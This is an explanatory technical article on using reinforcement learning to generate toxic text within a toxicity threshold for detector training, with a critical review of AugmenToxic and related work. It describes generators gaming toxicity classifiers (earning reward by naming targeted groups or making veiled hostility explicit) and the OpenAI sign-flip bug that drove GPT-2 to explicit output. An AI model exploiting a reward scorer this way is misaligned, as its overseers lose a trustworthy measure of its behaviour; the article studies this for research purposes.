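# Keeping generated toxic text within a toxicity threshold by reinforcement learning from human feedback

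## Why toxic text is generated on purpose, and how reinforcement learning steers it

Controlled generation of toxic text means training a language model (a program that writes by predicting one word after another) to produce insults, threats or hateful remarks at a chosen level of toxicity. Most projects that do this want training data for toxicity detectors, the classifiers that online platforms use to find abusive comments. Toxic text is also used to test the safeguards of chatbots and moderation systems, and to make simulated online discussions about as rude as real ones. Reinforcement learning is one way to reach the chosen level. The model writes a text, a classifier or a human rater judges it, and training then makes the model more likely to write the kinds of text that were judged better.

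### Too few toxic comments

Toxic text is generated on purpose because labelled datasets contain too little of it. The Jigsaw dataset, a public collection of online comments labelled by humans, contains 143,346 nontoxic comments and 16,225 toxic ones, according to *AugmenToxic* (Bodaghi, Fung and Schmitt), a study that enlarged the toxic part with generated paraphrases. A detector that answered "nontoxic" every time would be right about 90% of the time on this data but would catch no toxic comments. Real detectors rarely go that far, but the imbalance biases them toward "nontoxic", so they do well on harmless comments and badly on toxic ones. Narrower categories are even scarcer. *Data Boost* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) used 99,603 tweets, of which only 4.9% were labelled "hateful".

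There are simpler ways to handle the shortage of toxic comments than generating more. Dropping nontoxic comments until the two classes balance throws away useful data. Repeating the toxic comments risks the detector memorising them. Giving missed toxic comments more weight during training requires somebody to estimate how harmful a miss is. None of these methods adds new toxic sentences to the training data, which is the main argument for generating them.

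Generating text creates a labelling problem, though. Researchers often give a generated text the label of the comment it came from, but Bodaghi and colleagues object that the new text may not be toxic. A paraphrase can easily lose the insult, and if it is still labelled "toxic" in the dataset, the detector learns from a mislabelled example.

Asking an ordinary chatbot for toxic text does not solve this either. *ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) reports that models with safety training resist the request or return something bland, while models without much control tend to write text that is full of toxic keywords but makes little sense. So the generator has to be steered, and somebody has to decide how toxic the text needs to be.

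### Floor, ceiling and band

That decision is usually expressed as a limit on a toxicity score. A classifier gives each text a score from 0 to 1, which is usually its estimate of the probability that readers would call the text toxic. A floor is a lower limit on the score, a ceiling is an upper limit, and a band is the range between them. For example, with an invented floor of 0.5 and ceiling of 0.8, a text scoring 0.65 is in the band, one scoring 0.3 is below the floor, and one scoring 0.95 is above the ceiling.

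The toxicity limit a project needs depends on what the text is for. Augmenting a detector's training data requires at least a minimum score, so that text labelled "toxic" is toxic. Making a chatbot safer requires a maximum. A simulated discussion forum probably needs a range, because real users are seldom consistently polite or consistently at their worst. In all these cases, a higher score indicates greater classifier confidence that a text is toxic, but does not directly measure how severe the toxicity is. A mild but unmistakable insult can therefore score 0.95.

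The simplest way to stay within a limit is rejection sampling, which draws texts from an unchanged model and keeps only those that pass. This works well when the pass rate, the share of texts that meet the limit, is high. At a hypothetical pass rate of one in fifty, it takes about fifty drafts to get one usable text. Reinforcement learning raises the pass rate by changing the model.

### How the training works

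A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one, and repeats. Developers first teach it a particular task by supervised fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of the output they want, such as sentences paired with good paraphrases. Supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments makes a model write more toxically, but it rewards the model for imitating the examples token by token and doesn't measure how toxic a finished text is.

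Reinforcement learning needs a reward model, a function that gives each finished text a number for the generator to maximise. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), that function is learned from people's judgements. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early application of RLHF to large language models at OpenAI. Human labellers saw four possible continuations of a passage and chose the best one, for instance the most positive and happy. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict these choices. About 5,000 comparisons were enough for simple matters of style. The generator, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, produced two million continuations during its training. That was far too many to pay people to read, so the reward model scored them instead.

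A project can use an existing toxicity classifier as the reward model instead of collecting new labels. The human feedback then comes indirectly, through the labels used to train the classifier. Bodaghi and colleagues call their method RLHF partly because of these labels. This is a looser use of the term than Ziegler's, and the difference matters in practice because nobody has checked whether the people who labelled the classifier's data would agree with its scores for the generator's texts.

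The usual algorithm for the training itself is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for whatever chooses the actions, here the generator choosing tokens. PPO repeats four steps:

1. The generator writes a batch of texts in response to a set of prompts. Ziegler and colleagues used 1,024 per batch for their style experiments.
2. The reward model scores each text.
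3. The algorithm compares each reward with the reward it expected for that prompt. The difference is the advantage. If a text earns 0.7 where 0.5 was the expectation (invented numbers), the advantage is +0.2.
4. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in texts that beat expectation and lowers it for those that disappointed. It does so within limits: once a token's probability has moved a set margin away from where it stood when the generator wrote the text, a further move in that direction brings no further gain.

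The third step matters because raw scores are misleading. An already hostile prompt will yield high toxicity scores whatever the generator does, so the generator should get no credit for them. The expected reward, or baseline, usually comes from a second network that learns to predict rewards. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, did without that network. They had the generator write one more text for the same prompt, taking the most likely token each time, and used that text's reward as the baseline.

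PPO alone will ruin the text because it optimizes only for reward, not for good English. Training therefore keeps a reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before reinforcement learning, and reduces the reward further as the generator's probabilities move away from those of the copy. This reduction is called the KL penalty because it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the distance between the two models. A larger weight β on the penalty keeps the generator closer to its old way of writing but leaves it less room to increase the reward.

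Ziegler and colleagues use the KL penalty to keep the output varied and to keep the generator producing the kinds of text on which the reward model is still valid. In their style tasks, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent, because they had asked the labellers only about style. When they removed it, the two sample continuations they print for one prompt were the same string of repeated words. PPO's own limit would not have prevented this, because it only restricts how far each update moves the generator from the version that produced the last batch. Thousands of small updates can still move the generator far from the starting model, whereas the KL penalty is always based on the distance from that model.

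### The same loop with the sign changed

This loop can make text more or less toxic, depending on whether the reward favors toxicity or its absence. Faal and colleagues built theirs to lower toxicity, with a small GPT-2 as the generator, a toxicity classifier in the reward, PPO for the updates and a KL penalty against the original model. Schmitt co-wrote both this detoxification paper and *AugmenToxic*.

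A toxicity classifier's errors can bias a generator in either direction, depending on whether training penalises or rewards toxicity. Faal and colleagues report that toxicity classifiers raise many false alarms when a text merely mentions a group that is often the target of abuse, such as Muslims or Black people. A generator trained to be less toxic can then learn to avoid mentioning these groups. One would expect a generator trained to be more toxic to do the opposite, since it could earn reward just for naming them, without writing anything that a reader would call toxic. Faal and colleagues designed their reward model to reduce this bias, and a project that raises toxicity has at least as much reason to do so.

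An accident at OpenAI showed how small a change can make reinforcement learning produce offensive text instead of avoiding it. While Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to write positive, happy continuations, a code change flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Training now favoured the text that humans would rate lowest, while the penalty still kept the output close to natural language, probably because it was part of the reward and the two flips cancelled out for that term. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The paper describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep at the time and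 noticed the problem only after training had finished.

The episode is a single anecdote without measurements, and it involved human ratings of sentiment, not a toxicity score, but it is still informative about generating toxic text on purpose. The KL penalty kept the text readable but did nothing to make it harmless. With no upper limit on the reward, training pushed the output past "somewhat negative" to an extreme, where it settled on a single kind of content. This is a poor outcome for anyone who wants a varied dataset at a moderate level of toxicity.

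### Data Boost, HateGAN and ToxiGen

By 2020, researchers were using reward signals for data augmentation, but the now-standard reinforcement learning loop had not yet reached this field. The early systems differed mainly in what they measured, and none aimed at a particular level of toxicity.

*Data Boost* steered GPT-2 during generation without changing its weights. For each class of text, Liu and colleagues listed words that were frequent in that class and rare outside it, using 1,000 words per class for offensive tweets. At every token, the system adjusted GPT-2's internal state to increase a reward, which was the next token's similarity to the listed words minus a KL penalty for departing from ordinary GPT-2 output. The penalty's weight doubled when the text strayed too far from that output and halved when it stayed very close.

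The system therefore controlled how closely a tweet's vocabulary resembled that of a class. The generated tweets did help detectors when real data was very scarce. With 1% of the offensive-language dataset as real training data, adding generated tweets raised a detector's F1 (a measure that combines the share of its alarms that are right with the share of cases it catches) from 0.389 to 0.513. A training set of the same size made up entirely of real tweets gave an F1 of 0.814, so the generated tweets were a weak substitute. The system could not control how toxic a tweet was, because a tweet could use many words from the "hateful" list and be mild, or use none and be vicious. Liu and colleagues found only marginal gains for sarcasm and metaphor, which have few telltale words, and the method would presumably also struggle with veiled hostility.

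*HateGAN* (Cao and Lee, 2020) came closer to the kind of toxicity reward discussed here. It trained a generator of short tweets against a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish generated tweets from real ones. The reward was the discriminator's realism score plus a weighted score from a toxicity classifier, which covered general toxicity and attacks on identity groups. A half-written tweet cannot be scored meaningfully, so the system completed it several times at random, scored the completions and used their average score as the reward for the latest word.

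Here a classifier did control the toxicity, but only by pushing it upward. The reward kept growing with the toxicity score, and there was no minimum score a tweet had to reach. A tweet could also make up for a low toxicity score by looking very realistic, or the reverse, and the weight on the toxicity score determined how much of one was needed to offset the other.

*HateGAN* improved the detectors, but by less than the headline suggests. Across three detectors and two datasets, F1 on the hate class rose by about five points on average, but one of the six combinations accounted for 12 of the roughly 30 points gained in total. Simply repeating the existing hateful tweets gave a higher hate-class F1 than *HateGAN* in all six. For one detector, F1 was 48.2 with no augmentation, 51.4 with *HateGAN* and 56.2 with repetition. However, repetition lowered the share of that detector's hate alarms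 that were correct from 66.0% to 58.2%, while *HateGAN* raised it to 68.0%. Whether generated text is worth the effort therefore depends a good deal on how harmful false alarms are, and any later method ought to be compared with repetition too.

ToxiGen, a 2022 dataset on which Bodaghi and colleagues later tested their own method, used a classifier during decoding to influence the model's choice of words without changing the model itself. Such a classifier can push a text towards one label or the other, but keeping the finished text's toxicity above a minimum or within a range requires a further rule, either as a filter on the output or as part of the reward.

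## An experiment with a toxicity floor as the reward: AugmenToxic

In the AugmenToxic experiment, Bodaghi and colleagues trained a paraphrasing model with a reward that changes at a toxicity score of 0.7, the training threshold. They then discarded every finished text that scored below 0.3, the acceptance threshold for entering the dataset. Both thresholds are floors, and the study set no ceiling, so a text scoring 0.99 received the same reward as one scoring 0.7.

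Reinforcement learning raised the number of texts above the acceptance floor. But on the main dataset, most of those texts would have passed without it, and most of the reported improvement in toxicity detectors probably comes from a change in how the researchers tested them.

### Teaching the model to paraphrase

The generator was FLAN-T5-base, a small language model of about 250 million parameters that Google had already trained to follow instructions. Bodaghi and colleagues first taught it to paraphrase, using examples from PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), a Google dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words but do not always mean the same thing. They kept the 28,904 pairs that human checkers had marked as true paraphrases and used 80% of them for training, each with an instruction to paraphrase the first sentence without changing its meaning.

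AugmenToxic used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to save memory. LoRA freezes the model's own weights and trains small matrices added to its layers, which left about 7.7 million parameters to train, 3% of the total.

PAWS contains no toxic sentences, so at this stage the model learned only to reword. Its sentence pairs also overlap heavily, so a model trained on them would probably leave most words in place. A light rewording of an insulting comment usually keeps the insult, which probably explains much of what the fine-tuned model could do before reinforcement learning.

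### At most twenty steps of reinforcement learning

The fine-tuned model then served as the generator, and a frozen copy of it as the reference model. In each PPO step the generator paraphrased some sentences and Perspective API scored the results. Perspective API is a free toxicity classifier run by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. The toxicity part of the reward depends only on which side of 0.7 its score falls:

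$$r_{\text{toxic}} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if score} \geq 0.7 \\ -10 & \text{if score} < 0.7 \end{cases}$$

A paraphrase with a toxicity score of 0.69 therefore gets the same −10 as one with a score of 0.01. The authors made the penalty larger than the reward because they feared that, with rewards of +1 and −1, the generator might end up producing nontoxic text.

The full reward also includes the KL penalty:

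$$r = r_{\text{toxic}} - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{generator}}}{p_{\text{reference}}}$$

Here the two *p*'s are the probabilities that the generator and the reference model assign to the same output. Suppose the generator has become four times as likely as the reference model to write a certain paraphrase. With an invented β of 0.2, the deduction is 0.2 × log 4, or about 0.28, while the difference between passing and failing the floor is 11. Bodaghi and colleagues don't report β, the batch size or the learning rate for this stage, so readers cannot tell how strongly the penalty constrained the generator. Their printed formula first gives the penalty a plus sign by mistake, which would reward the generator for diverging from the reference model, and then writes it as the deduction shown here. The surrounding text makes clear that they meant a deduction.

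The choice of prompts is odder. According to the paper, the prompts for this stage also came from PAWS, so the generator had to turn neutral Wikipedia sentences into text that scored at least 0.7. A faithful paraphrase of an encyclopedia sentence should almost never score that high. Early in training, nearly every text would therefore earn −10, and PPO would have almost no better-than-expected texts to reinforce. The generator's behaviour did change later, so either some early paraphrases reached 0.7 or the actual procedure differed from the published description.

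Training was also short, at most 20 PPO steps. Even with batches of 1,024 texts, the size Ziegler and colleagues used for their style tasks, that would be about 20,000 texts, compared with two million in the OpenAI experiment. Over these steps ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with human paraphrases, nearly doubled from 0.416 to 0.798. This is surprising because the reward did not include overlap.

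### Is this human feedback?

Bodaghi and colleagues justify the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" by citing the human labels behind Perspective and those in PAWS. They say the PAWS labels play a central role in the PPO stage.

People produced both sets of labels, but neither set is a strong reason to call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback. The PAWS checkers judged whether two sentences mean the same thing, not whether they are toxic. Their labels shaped the fine-tuning and supplied the prompts for PPO, but the reward never used them. Perspective's labellers judged toxicity, but they did so before this generator existed, in comments that other people had written. Nobody rated the generator's paraphrases during training.

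It wouldn't be sensible to require a human rater at every step, and Ziegler and colleagues also had a model compute nearly all of the rewards. But their reward model had learned from human judgements of text that language models wrote for the task at hand. The reward in AugmenToxic is less directly tied to human judgement, because Perspective did not learn from judgements of text generated for this task. If the generator found a way of writing that Perspective overrates, no human label could correct the reward.

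The authors' criterion is also too broad to be very useful. Developers train most toxicity classifiers on human labels, so by this standard almost any classifier used as a reward would count as human feedback. "Reinforcement learning with a classifier reward" describes the method better. The authors later inspected scored outputs and set the acceptance threshold at 0.3, but they did not feed their impressions back into training.

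### How many texts passed the floor

To balance the Jigsaw dataset, the researchers asked for nine paraphrases of each of the 16,225 toxic comments, 146,025 in all, expecting to lose some. They removed unreadable texts, scored the rest with Perspective and kept those that scored 0.3 or above. They then did the same with 2,000 hateful prompts from ToxiGen, asking for one paraphrase of each.

AugmenToxic compared five ways of producing the paraphrases. Two used PPO, one with Perspective as the reward and the other with HateRoBERTa, a publicly available hate-speech classifier. The third used the fine-tuned model without reinforcement learning. The fourth was back-translation, which translates a comment into another language and back, and the fifth prompted the original FLAN-T5 for a paraphrase.

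| Method | Jigsaw texts kept | ToxiGen texts kept, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with Perspective | 122,951 of 146,025 (84%) | 1,894 (95%) |
| PPO with HateRoBERTa | 112,704 of 146,025 (77%) | 1,682 (84%) |
| Fine-tuning alone | 109,699 of 146,025 (75%) | 804 (40%) |
| Back-translation | 29,583 of 146,025 (20%) | 341 (17%) |
| Original FLAN-T5 | 8,691 of 15,763 (55%) | 139 (7%) |

On Jigsaw, fine-tuning alone produced 89% as many accepted texts as the full method. Reinforcement learning added 13,252 texts with Perspective and only 3,005 with HateRoBERTa. Someone who only wanted more texts above 0.3 could have skipped reinforcement learning and generated ten paraphrases per comment instead of nine. At a pass rate of 75%, the fine-tuned model would then have produced about 121,900 accepted texts, nearly as many as the full method.

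On ToxiGen, reinforcement learning more than doubled the yield. The most likely reason is that ToxiGen's hostility is mostly implicit. Jigsaw comments tend to carry their toxicity in particular words, which remain after light rewording, whereas a veiled remark may score low even when the paraphrase is perfect. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a critical review of research that relied on the classifier, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report that it systematically misses implicit hate speech. The generator could therefore have raised its scores by making veiled hostility explicit, a change unwelcome to anyone who chose ToxiGen because its hostility is hard to detect. Bodaghi and colleagues do not report how the 2,000 prompts scored, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from making hostility explicit.

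Rejection sampling could also have closed the ToxiGen gap, at least on average. The fine-tuned model would have needed about 4,700 drafts, or between two and three per prompt, to produce 1,894 passing texts. But it might never produce a passing paraphrase for some prompts, and reinforcement learning has an advantage on those.

The researchers probably should have tested back-translation with a stronger translator. They used FLAN-T5-base to translate into nine languages and back, and chose the languages by trial and error because the model produced unintelligible characters for some requests. A dedicated translation system might have done considerably better than 20%.

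These yields use a threshold of 0.3, but the reward was built around 0.7. The study does not report the share of texts scoring 0.7 or above, which would show directly whether training achieved its aim. It does report that over 20,000 of the generated Jigsaw texts, about 14% of all the drafts, scored above 0.9, so the pass rate at 0.7 could be anywhere from 14% to 84%. It gives no matching figure for the fine-tuned model. Reinforcement learning may have moved many texts from 0.4 to 0.8, an effect the yields at 0.3 would miss, or it may have done little beyond what the table shows.

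### One scorer as reward, filter and measure

The researchers used Perspective to set the reward, to choose which texts to keep and to produce the counts for comparing the methods. Any text whose toxicity it overrated therefore earned a reward, entered the dataset and counted as a success. Hartmann and colleagues describe the same pattern in language model development more broadly, where researchers have used Perspective to label data, filter it and grade the models trained on it. They conclude that using one tool for all three tasks rewards its errors instead of catching them.

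This arrangement also makes the comparison between the two reward models unfair. Bodaghi and colleagues take the higher yield of the Perspective-trained generator as evidence that Perspective is the better reward. But they measured yield with Perspective, and a generator trained on a classifier's scores should do well when evaluated with the same classifier. The order might have been different if they had used HateRoBERTa to measure yield.

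The authors were aware of the risk. They also scored the generated Jigsaw texts with HateRoBERTa and found the two classifiers "highly consistent", but they report only Perspective's results. The HateRoBERTa scores would have been valuable because that classifier played no part in training the winning generator.

Bodaghi and colleagues published one outside check, using HateBERT, a version of the language model BERT adapted to abusive language. They used it to score paraphrases of a test set, apparently the held-out PAWS sentences, and compared the generators with the reference model. In their table, the average increase in toxicity score is 28.42% for the generator trained with Perspective and 12.35% for the one trained with HateRoBERTa, but in the text of the article the figures are 21.68% and 7.57%. The same mismatch appears in their preprint and wasn't corrected in the published version.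 In both pairs of figures the increase is larger with Perspective as the reward, which is some evidence that its advantage isn't purely circular.

However, the check is only partial, because it did not cover the toxic paraphrases that went into the dataset. The percentage increase is also hard to interpret without the starting score. If neutral sentences started at a hypothetical average of 0.05, a 28% rise would bring them to 0.064, far below either threshold.

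Bodaghi and colleagues rightly criticise earlier work for judging generated text with a classifier trained on the generator's own data. They argue that Perspective is "data-agnostic", meaning that it does not depend on the data used in the experiment. But Perspective is not a clear improvement in this respect, because Jigsaw made both the classifier and the main dataset. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the labels in toxicity benchmarks usually come from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. Perspective's agreement with such a dataset is evidence that it follows the scheme, but not that the scheme describes toxicity well.

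It will soon be impossible to repeat the experiment with its original classifier. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day and February 2026 as the end of new requests for access. After the shutdown, another team could train a generator against a different classifier, but it could not rescore the AugmenToxic texts with the original one. Jigsaw also retrained the original classifier without version numbers while the service ran.

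### Better detectors or an easier test

Bodaghi and colleagues trained six toxicity detectors, first on the original Jigsaw data, with extra weight on the toxic comments, and then on balanced datasets that mixed human comments with generated ones. BERT achieved the best result. Its F1 rose from 82.19% after training on the original data to 97.28% with the texts from PPO with Perspective.

The two figures come from different tests. The appendix explains that the researchers split each dataset separately, with 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, so each version of the detector faced test texts drawn from its own dataset. The reported figures confirm this. Let π be the toxic share of a test set, *P* the precision (the share of alarms that are right) and *R* the recall (the share of toxic texts caught). Misses and false alarms together make up all the errors:

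$$1 - \text{accuracy} = \pi(1-R) + \pi R\,\frac{1-P}{P}$$

BERT trained on the original data had a recall of 89.83%, a precision of 75.75% and an accuracy of 96.04%. With these values, the equation becomes 0.0396 = 0.102π + 0.288π, so π is about 0.10, which matches the toxic share of the Jigsaw dataset. BERT trained on generated text had a recall of 97.65%, a precision of 96.91% and an accuracy of 97.27%, which gives π = 0.50.

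F1 depends heavily on this share, because with fewer nontoxic texts there are fewer chances for a false alarm. The first detector wrongly flagged about 3.3% of nontoxic comments. Give it 1,000 toxic and 1,000 nontoxic texts and keep its two error rates the same. It catches 898 toxic texts, misses 102 and raises 33 false alarms, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 898}{2 \times 898 + 33 + 102} \approx 93\%$$

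About 11 of the 15 points therefore appear without any generated text in the training data. The middle column below shows the same calculation for the other detectors. Those values are calculated from the published precision and recall and are not results from the study. All figures are F1 in percent.

| Detector | Original data, as reported | Same detector, recalculated for a half-toxic test | With texts from fine-tuning alone | With texts from PPO with Perspective |
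|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.2 | 93.0 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| RoBERTa | 84.1 | 91.5 | 96.6 | 97.0 |
| HateBERT | 84.6 | 91.5 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| BERTweet | 84.2 | 91.5 | 96.6 | 97.0 |
| CNN | 76.0 | 87.9 | 93.9 | 95.3 |
| CNN with fastText | 65.0 | 90.7 | 93.6 | 94.4 |

In every row, the change of test set accounts for more than half of the gain. Its share is largest for the last detector, at about 26 of the 29 points. The results with the original FLAN-T5 are consistent with this. That model generated only 8,691 texts for a dataset less than a fifth the size of the largest, and BERT still scored 94.4% on that dataset's half-toxic test set.

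If the detector trained on generated text kept the same error rates on a test set where 10% of comments were toxic, as in the original Jigsaw data, its F1 would be about 87%, compared with 82% for the detector trained without generated text. If real, that five-point gain would still be worthwhile.

Of the 139,176 toxic texts in the largest dataset, 88% are generated, so a random split gives the test set about the same proportion. The recall of 97.65% therefore mostly measures recall on paraphrases that Perspective had already rated as toxic, and a detector that had learned Perspective's mistakes would score higher by repeating them.

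The split creates a second problem. Each toxic comment contributed itself and, on average, between seven and eight accepted paraphrases. Bodaghi and colleagues describe a random split and do not mention keeping the paraphrases of one comment together. If they assigned each text separately, with 70% going into training, almost every paraphrase in the test set had another version of the same comment in the training set. A detector can recognise a reworded version of a comment it was trained on without being any better at recognising new comments.

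Reinforcement learning accounts for very little of the gain. F1 was 0.4 to 0.8 points higher than with texts from fine-tuning alone for five detectors, and 1.5 points higher for the plain CNN. Even these small differences can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because the dataset made with it was about 10% larger and each dataset had its own test set.

The ToxiGen results deserve even less weight. They include no detector trained without generated text, and some of the figures can't be right. F1 is an average of precision and recall, so it must lie between them, yet for BERT with texts from the HateRoBERTa-trained generator the paper reports a precision of 97.12%, a recall of 96.22% and an F1 of 97.43%.

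In a follow-up, *PPO-CIS*, the same team (Bodaghi, Fung and Schmitt, 2026) reported a less favorable measurement after using the AugmenToxic dataset to train detectors for a faster moderation system. Their most accurate BERT detector reached an F1 of 97.22% on the validation texts, but 93.28% on 5,000 balanced texts held out from the same dataset. With 5,000 texts, chance should rarely change the F1 by more than about a point. On 2,000 ToxiGen statements kept out of the detectors' training, F1 was 92.92%. That is a respectable score on unfamiliar data, though they did not test a detector trained on the original Jigsaw comments for comparison.

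Two comparisons would settle most of this. One would test the detectors trained with and without generated text on the same human-written comments, none of which has a paraphrase in the training data. The other would add a detector trained on repeated copies of the toxic comments, a method that gave a higher F1 than generated tweets in the HateGAN experiments. Bodaghi and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that repetition is inadequate, but they did not test it themselves. These comparisons matter because previous research on synthetic data for hate-speech detection has had mixed results, according to *ToxiLab* (Hui, Guo and colleagues, 2025).

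## What a toxicity score means and how a threshold is set on it

The AugmenToxic experiment required a minimum Perspective toxicity score of 0.7 for training and 0.3 for acceptance. The score estimates how likely readers are to call a text toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. In some collections of texts, it overstates that likelihood. What a threshold lets through depends on the texts, the raters and the classifier version, and a project can only find out by having people rate a sample.

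### Likely to be called toxic, or very toxic

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make someone leave the discussion. Jigsaw intends a score of 0.8 to mean that about eight in ten readers would call the comment toxic, not that it is 80% as bad as a comment can be.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, the published definition of toxicity requires both rudeness and a likely effect on the discussion, but Jigsaw's instructions let raters label a comment toxic for either one alone. The score is based on these labels.

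Two examples with invented scores show how this affects a threshold. A mild insult that almost every reader would recognise as rude scores 0.95. A text containing a coded slur, an innocent-looking expression that members of a hate group use for people they want gone, scores only 0.15, because most readers would miss the slur and a classifier trained on their labels has little evidence that the text is toxic. A floor of 0.7 keeps the mild insult and discards the more serious text. A band of 0.4 to 0.6, intended to select moderately toxic text, discards both.

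Such a band contains text that the classifier cannot confidently label as toxic or non-toxic. Readers would disagree about some of it, such as sarcasm, heated political argument or rough jokes between friends. Other text is written in a way the classifier handles badly, even though readers would agree about it. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Another version of the insult that scored 0.5 would have been just as abusive.

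A middle band of scores is a poor choice for training data because, if the scores are accurate, about half of readers would disagree with whichever label a text gets. The band is more useful for finding hard cases for people to label.

Perspective also offers a separate "severe toxicity" score, which is closer to what these projects need but is still a probability that readers would apply the stronger description. A project looking for mild insults could use it as a ceiling, requiring a high toxicity score and a low severe-toxicity score. This would select the mild text above, but no combination of the two scores would select the coded slur.

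### How to measure severity

The direct way to measure severity is to ask people to rate it. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) gave raters four options, "very toxic", "toxic", "unsure" and "not toxic", then coded the answers as −2, −1, 0 and 1 and averaged them. Graded ratings like these are cheap to collect, but this scale mixes severity with doubt. A comment that everyone marks "unsure" averages 0, and so does one that half the raters call toxic and the other half not toxic. It would be better to record "unsure" separately and leave it out of the average.

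Raters' habits can also distort scores on a rating scale. Some raters favour one end of the scale, and a rater who has just seen several very offensive comments may stop noticing moderately offensive ones. Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021), in *Ruddit*, avoided both problems by asking only for comparisons. They showed people four Reddit comments at a time and asked which was the most offensive and which the least. This method, called best–worst scaling, is efficient because one answer gives the order of five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the two middle comments unordered.

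Each of the 6,000 comments appeared in eight different sets of four, and six people judged each set, which gives 48 judgements per comment. The score is the share of judgements that picked the comment as most offensive minus the share that picked it as least offensive, so it ranges from −1 to 1. A hypothetical comment picked as most offensive 20 times and as least offensive 4 times would score (20 − 4)/48, or about 0.33. To check that the scores were reproducible, Hada and colleagues repeatedly split the judgements into two random halves and computed the scores from each half. The scores from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.88.

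Best–worst scores, though, measure a comment's toxicity relative to the others in its collection, so adding a batch of vicious comments would lower the scores of the rest. A score of 0.3 in one collection may not represent the same level of toxicity as 0.3 in another unless the two share some comments.

An item-response scale is more ambitious. Psychologists developed item-response models to score exams whose questions differ in difficulty, and Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied one to 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The intended spectrum runs from supportive speech through neutral remarks, bias, hostility, dehumanisation and violence to calls for genocide. Raters never placed a comment on it directly. They answered ten graded questions, on matters such as disrespect, insult and violence,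 and the model worked out the position from the answers:

$$\log \frac{p_{k}}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - d - r - t_k$$

The left side is the log odds that a rater gives a comment label *k* on a question instead of the next lower label. These odds rise with the comment's severity θ. They fall with the difficulty *d* of the question (fewer comments call for killing than show disrespect), the rater's reluctance *r* to choose high labels, and the difficulty *t* of that particular step. If two raters differ by 1 in reluctance, their odds of choosing the higher label differ by a factor of about 2.7. The model estimates each rater's reluctance and corrects for it, so a comment doesn't get a lower severity estimate just because its raters were lenient. To make raters comparable, Kennedy and colleagues gave each rater 6 comments from a shared reference set and 20 others.

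They also measured how well the toxicity score from Jigsaw's Perspective tracks this scale. The correlation was 0.655, against about 0.84 for language models trained on the scale itself. Squaring these figures shows that Perspective's score accounts for about 43% of the variation in severity, and the trained models for about 71%. The comparison is a little unfair to Perspective, because the scale covers hatred of groups, whereas Perspective also counts rudeness aimed at nobody in particular and isn't designed to tell supportive comments from neutral ones. Even allowing for this, a toxicity threshold is a crude way to select for severity.

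A project could train a small model on either kind of scale and use it alongside the toxicity score. A minimum toxicity score would justify the label, and a band of severity scores would set the degree. The band cannot be very narrow, because the model's severity scores would be imprecise. The best model that Hada and colleagues trained on their comments had a mean squared error of 0.025, or a typical error of about 0.16 on the scale from −1 to 1. With errors of that size, a band only 0.2 wide would let in many texts that belong outside it.

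### Whose judgement the score predicts

None of these scales helps with the coded slur if the raters don't know the code. Members of the targeted group are more likely to know it, so the choice of raters can change which texts count as toxic.

Goyal and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw tested how much it changes. They took 25,500 comments from a public collection of news comments, two thirds of them chosen because they mentioned African American or LGBTQ people. Each comment received five ratings from each of three groups of American raters. One group identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and the control group as neither.

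On average, the groups nearly agreed on toxicity. The control group's odds of rating a comment as more toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ group, so if half of the LGBTQ raters called a comment toxic, about 49% of the control raters would too. The difference between the control and African American groups was even smaller and could have been due to chance. Those two groups differed more on threats. The control group's odds of seeing a threat were 0.714 times those of the African American group, so if half of the African American raters saw a comment as a threat, only about 42% of the control raters would.

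The groups' ratings differed more on individual comments than on average. The African American and control groups' mean toxicity ratings differed by at least one point on the four-point scale for about 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ and control groups' ratings differed by that much for 12.5%. The control group's rating was higher for some of these comments and lower for others. Of the comments with these differences, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the groups agreed exactly.

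Rater identity probably decides the label of fewer than one comment in eight, because groups of five are small and chance probably explains a good part of the disagreement between them. If individual ratings of a comment varied with a standard deviation of one point (an invented figure), two groups of five drawn from the same population would differ by at least a full point about 11% of the time. Ratings of clearly harmless comments vary less than that, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement. The odds ratios are firmer evidence, and they suggest small shifts for general toxicity and larger ones for threats.

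*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, found a clearer pattern in a larger survey, which asked 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. People who had been harassed were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic, as were LGBTQ+ people and young adults, who have historically been at greater risk of harassment.

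Someone setting a threshold should choose raters from the people the detector is meant to protect, and keep each rating so that others can recompute the labels. Perspective's users can't do either. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were, so no one can tell whose judgement a score of 0.7 predicts.

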